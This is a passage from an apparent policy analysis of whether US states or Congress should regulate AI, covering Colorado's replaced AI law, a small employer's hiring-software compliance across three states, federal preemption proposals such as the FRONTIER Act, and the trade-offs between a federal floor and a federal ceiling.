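Crenshaw and Richards do not mention that SB 24-205 exempted small deployers from some requirements. A company with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not need a risk management program, its own impact assessment or a public statement about its AI systems. To qualify, it had to use the system as the developer intended, avoid training the system on its own data, and pass on any impact assessment the developer supplied. Many small firms could probably have met these conditions, since 63% of the AI users in the Chamber's survey rely mostly or entirely on tools from other companies.

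The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no exemption based on business size. The rewrite helped large deployers more than small ones, because a 40-person company that met the old law's conditions would already have been exempt from the risk programs and impact assessments that the legislature removed. Such a company's other duties are much the same under both laws.

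Several provisions should limit the burden on small firms. These firms have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure and review requirements, and until 2030 a business will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 employees for the first year, so routine inspections of small firms are unlikely.

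An owner could still come under the law by accident. SB 26-189 generally excludes a chatbot if no one intends to use it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid doing so. But an owner who pastes 60 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and interviews the five it ranks highest is probably using covered technology. The chatbot's developer may not have to give the owner any documentation, because developers' duties cover only systems sold or configured for such decisions. The owner would then have to write the explanations to rejected applicants without much help, although the law requires details about the system only to the extent that the developer has provided them.

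### One hiring tool in three states

A hypothetical company has 40 employees, some of them in Colorado, California and Illinois, and $8 million in annual revenue. It buys software that scores résumés, and a manager reads the highest-scoring ones and decides whom to interview. The company does not trade in personal data, so CalPrivacy's rules do not apply to it, but other state rules do.

| State rule | Status in December 2026 | What the company must do |
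|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | Tell applicants that it uses AI in hiring; avoid uses that discriminate, including using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait |
| California civil rights rules on automated hiring | In force since October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory tools; keep the related records for four years |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Applies to decisions from January 1, 2027 | Give notice; explain a rejection within 30 days; offer data correction and human review; keep records for three years |

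The Illinois and California rules extend existing employment discrimination law to AI. California's applies to employers with at least five employees, and Illinois's to those with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that xAI's lawsuit might delay Colorado's law.

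The company could handle most of this work with one procedure. It could post a notice on its application page, worded to meet the Illinois requirements, telling everyone that software scores résumés and whom to ask for more information. Keeping all its records for four years satisfies both California's and Colorado's rules. It can ask the vendor for test results and check its own rejections for signs of discrimination once for all three states, and train one manager to review rejections when applicants ask.

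Colorado adds the most work. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language, and explain how to request more information, correct data and ask for a review. If the job attracts 200 applicants from Colorado, the company must send nearly 200 messages, though a template should work for most of them. The company could send the same message to applicants in the other two states or limit it to Colorado.

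A single national rule would save the company some of the cost of finding all this out. The work would get harder if the company grew large enough for CalPrivacy's rules to apply. Colorado covers software whose output affects the outcome, including by scoring or ranking, while California covers it only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The same software, used by the same manager, would be covered in Colorado but perhaps not in California. If California did cover it, the company would have to acknowledge applicants' requests for information within 10 business days and answer them within 45 days, according to the National Law Review, while also meeting Colorado's 30-day deadline. Crenshaw raised this kind of problem in the Chamber's June 2025 comments to CalPrivacy, warning that differing definitions of "consequential" and "significant" decisions would create uncertainty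 and duplicate work. He was right, and uniformity alone would remove that problem.

### Small companies that build AI

Crenshaw's argument applies better to the startup that sells the résumé software than to the company that buys it. A coffee chain can avoid these laws by not using AI for hiring, but the startup can't, because its product is meant to influence hiring decisions. Under SB 26-189, a developer of any size must document its system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, tell customers about material updates, and keep records for three years. Its customers in other states will want different information for their own notices. A large vendor can spread the cost of this work over thousands of customers, while a startup may have only a dozen.

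Relatively few small businesses are in this position. In the Chamber's survey, 8% of small businesses that use AI build most or all of it themselves, and Colorado does not treat a company as a developer if it makes a tool only for internal use. Colorado's law also gives small vendors some protection. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's violations. A large customer therefore cannot use its bargaining power to push its own liability onto a startup.

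Such startups' compliance costs would still be the most useful evidence Crenshaw could offer. He and Richards do not report what any small developer has spent on compliance, or name one that has withdrawn a product from a state because of its AI law.

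## Should states wait for Congress to act?

A single national rule would spare small employers and startups some work, but Congress has not passed one. Critics of Crenshaw's position see no reason for states to wait. They argue that AI is already harming people, that states have the authority to protect their residents, and that Congress will be able to learn from state laws what works. Most were responding to the White House or a bill in Congress rather than to Crenshaw, but their argument applies to his position too.

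### The case for acting now

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said at the Washington panel in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He called states "laboratories of democracy" that can give federal lawmakers examples to build on. According to Keith, Fiefia's bill would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew the bill earlier in the year and plans to bring it back, although the White House has called it unfixable.

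Fiefia would have Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave states in charge of matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Much of his own bill seems to address the risks he would leave to Congress, so it makes most sense as a stopgap. Alan Butler, the privacy advocate on the same panel, also wants Congress to lead and objects only to a federal law that would replace strong state protections with weaker ones.

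State attorneys general take a similar position. In September 2026, 26 of them from both parties asked congressional leaders to regulate the AI industry immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited recent incidents as evidence that unchecked development threatens the financial system and critical infrastructure. Minnesota's Keith Ellison added that the federal law must not preempt state AI rules and must let state attorneys general enforce it.

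These officials have their own powers to defend. State attorneys general also fought preemption in the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024, as the law firm Kelley Drye (2025) noted. CalPrivacy opposed the same bills because they would have overridden parts of California's privacy law.

In June 2025, 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress to oppose a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025). A year later, more than 200 legislators from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze in a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Fiefia signed it, as did Robert Rodriguez and Brianna Titone, who had sponsored Colorado's SB 24-205. The signers describe parents struggling to protect children from chatbots that recommend self-harm, and argue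 that Congress should not repeat its experience with social media, when companies wrote their own rules.

A Michigan legislator answered the patchwork complaint in a statement published by the consumer group Public Citizen, saying that every AI law in Michigan protects people from blatant harassment, deception or fraud. That is a good defense of Michigan's laws, but it is less helpful for Colorado's, which also requires paperwork from companies that have treated everyone fairly.

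An article from the legal affairs site Lawfare, reproduced on the New York State Senate's page *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, argues that supporters of preemption offer a "false choice" between a patchwork of state laws and a coherent federal law. It says the real alternative to the patchwork is almost no lasting federal law. Congress's record mostly supports this claim.

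### What Congress has done

The 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, considered many AI bills but passed no general AI law. In those years, senators urged Congress in a bipartisan "road map" to look for gaps in existing law, and a House task force recommended that each agency handle AI in its own field.

Congress also considered a national privacy bill with a section on civil rights and algorithms that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required organizations to adopt basic AI governance practices. The sponsors deleted that section from their June 2024 draft, IAPP reported, and the bill never became law. Only weeks before the deletion, Colorado's legislature had passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination.

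In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Richards (2025), Crenshaw's C_TEC colleague, cited the act as proof that Congress can legislate on AI. He was defending a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which a House committee had put in that year's budget bill. Richards said the moratorium would give Congress "breathing room" to write a national framework while still letting states enforce their general laws.

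*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that the moratorium's wording was broad enough to block lawsuits over fraud, wrongful death and insurance denials if an AI system was involved. It also objected that the moratorium would set aside state laws without replacing them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the debate revealed pressure to centralize authority that outlasted the vote. Events over the next 18 months support this view. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, praised the framework as a way to prevent a "50-state patchwork" in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) statement. By June, according to Stan (2026)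 in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, the White House was offering to support children's online safety rules, age verification and protection against digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws. The offer suggests that the White House did not have the votes for preemption alone.

Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had written for the largest models. It would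 also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

In their June letter, the state legislators complained that this draft contained no federal framework to replace state protections. They overstated the case, because the draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day and required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Their objection about discrimination was stronger. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the draft left civil rights out. Fiefia objected to the time limit, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

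Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers would have to publish a safety framework, submit to an annual independent audit and report serious incidents, according to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could help enforce the act, which would meet one of Ellison's two demands.

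In return, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risk from these models. They could still regulate deployers, protect minors and enforce general laws. The bill would therefore do almost nothing about the problem Crenshaw describes. A coffee shop does not train frontier models, so limiting state rules for developers would do little for it. Of his three examples, the federal bill could affect only the New York bill, because it would leave in place Colorado's rules for hiring software and CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisions.

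On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a revised summary that replaced even this limited preemption with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What came of the president's order

While Congress debated, the administration tried to act without it. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to some leftover federal broadband money. Butler argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

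No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI sued over SB 24-205, but Colorado replaced the law before a judge ruled. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, found no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money, though it seems to have overlooked the Colorado case. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement is not a ruling either, and Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that it centered on a Colorado law the state had already repealed.

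The Justice Department next opposed a narrow law, Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against the ban, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said it would not challenge state laws that protect consumers and children, and Crenshaw cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with similar images, as a model of good AI legislation. If the administration opposes Minnesota's law as well as Colorado's, states can't assume it will leave a law alone just because the law is narrow.

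### Crenshaw's reply

Crenshaw and his colleagues can answer that residents would still have some protection while they wait, because laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to AI. This argument has become more convincing since he and Richards made it. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that on October 14, 2026, attorneys general in eight states sued OpenAI under their ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive practices, without needing an AI statute. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

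A lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and only if that person or an official finds out. If a résumé-scoring tool ranks a woman's application 180th out of 200, she may have a good discrimination claim under existing law but never learn that software was involved. Colorado's new law would require the employer to tell her. General fraud and discrimination laws usually don't, and this is the best argument for AI-specific rules.

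Crenshaw also objects that one state's law binds companies elsewhere. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a constitutional version of this argument in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. He said that the federal government alone is responsible for matters that affect the nation's economic and political stability, so its failure to act on such a matter does not entitle the states to act.

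In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how businesses operate in other states. Crenshaw's objection works better as a political argument, because an Ohio shop owner can't vote for Colorado's legislators, while Congress represents both states. Still, the shop owner comes under Colorado's law only by doing business there, and that business affects people in Colorado.

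Crenshaw's strongest point, made in his U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) statement on the executive order, is that only Congress can provide lasting certainty. Butler agrees that overriding state laws is a job for Congress, and the order's record suggests they are both right. Colorado's record also supports Crenshaw's argument. The state passed a law, postponed it and replaced it within about two years, so a company that prepared early would have wasted part of the work.

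However, a temporary ban on state laws would not provide that certainty. In January 2026, a coalition supported a ban while Congress developed a durable national framework, in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). If Congress then failed to agree, the state laws would return and businesses would face the same uncertainty again. A ban could also make agreement less likely, since state laws are a large part of why the industry wants a federal law.

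### What would replace the state laws?

Critics can also point out that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary standards. Its only example of a new law that fills a gap is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with one kind of abuse. If Congress followed this advice, the rejected applicant in Colorado would keep her right to sue for discrimination but could lose her rights to notice, an explanation and human review, and the Chamber proposes nothing specific to replace them.

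The administration is not keen on new rules either. Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws in September 2026, arguing that existing ones are enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November, his department created a second task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Better enforcement would help people whom AI has harmed, but it would not create the duties that state laws impose before harm occurs.

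Congress could still combine preemption with real obligations, as the FRONTIER Act does for the largest developers. There is no comparable proposal for hiring, lending or housing, the areas where Crenshaw most wants state rules removed.

### The model Crenshaw found in the states

Crenshaw has himself argued that Congress should learn from the states. In a January 2024 RealClearPolicy article, *What Congress Can Learn From the States on Data Privacy*, he complained that Congress still had no agreement almost 2,000 days after California enacted the first comprehensive state privacy law. He wrote that Congress "does not have to reinvent the wheel" because states as different as Oregon, Virginia, Texas and Tennessee had adopted what he called the Consensus Privacy Approach. This approach gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, and leaves enforcement to attorneys general rather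 than private lawsuits. He wanted Congress to adopt it nationally, with strong preemption of state laws.

This supports the critics more than Crenshaw might like. If Congress had banned state privacy laws in 2018 while it looked for a national solution, the other states could not have developed the alternative to California's law that he prefers. Those states also reached a fair degree of uniformity without federal help. Crenshaw could reasonably reply that experiments should end once they have produced a good answer. But that supports preempting states after they have found a model, and the 2025 moratorium would have stopped them before they found one.

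Crenshaw's 2024 article also praised the state model for letting people decline some automated processing in lending, housing and employment. Less than two years later, he and Richards attacked California's opt-out from automated decisions as a rule that would break companies' services. The two rights may differ in scope, but the criticism is awkward for him because he had presented the general idea as a strength.

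States may be moving toward a consensus on some AI rules without Congress. The Associated Press found in June 2026 that states had retreated from broad attempts to regulate AI, including efforts to hold developers responsible for bias, and were passing more targeted laws. An Illinois bill that passed almost unanimously borrowed from California's and New York's laws on the largest models and added an independent audit. The FRONTIER Act contains the same main elements. States agree much less on hiring, where Colorado, California and Illinois have different rules.

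Colorado was a less informative experiment than either side suggests. Crenshaw can call SB 24-205 a failure, and his critics can say that it was better for one state to make the mistake than the whole country. But a state experiment is only informative if the law takes effect, and the legislature replaced this one before it did, so nobody learned how much it would have cost or how many people it would have helped.

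### A floor or a ceiling

Even if Congress acts, the effect on businesses and residents will depend on how strict the national law is and whether states can go beyond it.

| National law | Cost of divergence | Protection for residents |
|---|---|---|
| Light ceiling | Disappears for the subjects covered | Falls in states with stronger laws |
| Strict ceiling | Disappears for the subjects covered | Rises in most states, but none can add to it |
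| Light floor | Mostly remains | Rises a little in states without laws and stays the same elsewhere |
| Strict floor | Shrinks if few states go further | Rises in most states, and any state can add to it |

Suppose Congress required employers only to tell applicants that they use AI. If that law were a ceiling, which states could not exceed, a 40-person company with applicants in three states could post one notice and would not have to provide the explanations and reviews Colorado requires. If it were a floor, which states could exceed, the company would have to post the notice and still follow Colorado's rules. If Congress instead made Colorado's rules the national floor, the company could follow one procedure everywhere unless a state went further. It would spend less on handling differences between states but more on meeting strict rules, because it would have to send explanations to every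 rejected applicant in the country.

Crenshaw wants the light ceiling, and Butler is closest to the strict floor. Butler would rely on ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. This would give companies less certainty than a ceiling, because states could still add requirements that a company can obey alongside the federal ones.

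Critics of the June draft feared that a ceiling would also become outdated. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft would turn the floor set by states into "a federal ceiling" and stop them from responding to new harms. Congress's slowness supports this concern, since a gap in a federal ceiling stays open until Congress returns to the subject. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the act's July version already had one gap because it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Fiefia's Utah bill would protect whistleblowers.

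A federal minimum can also become outdated. Congress has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and most states now require more, so national employers deal with many different rates. Employers manage this partly because it's easy to tell which of two wages is higher. It's harder to tell which of two AI rules is more protective. One state might make companies keep hiring records for years so that applicants can prove discrimination, while another makes them delete the same records quickly to protect applicants' privacy. Both states could claim that their rule is more protective than the federal standard. Unless Trahan's bill says who decides whether they are right, companies may have to wait for the courts to decide which state laws stand.
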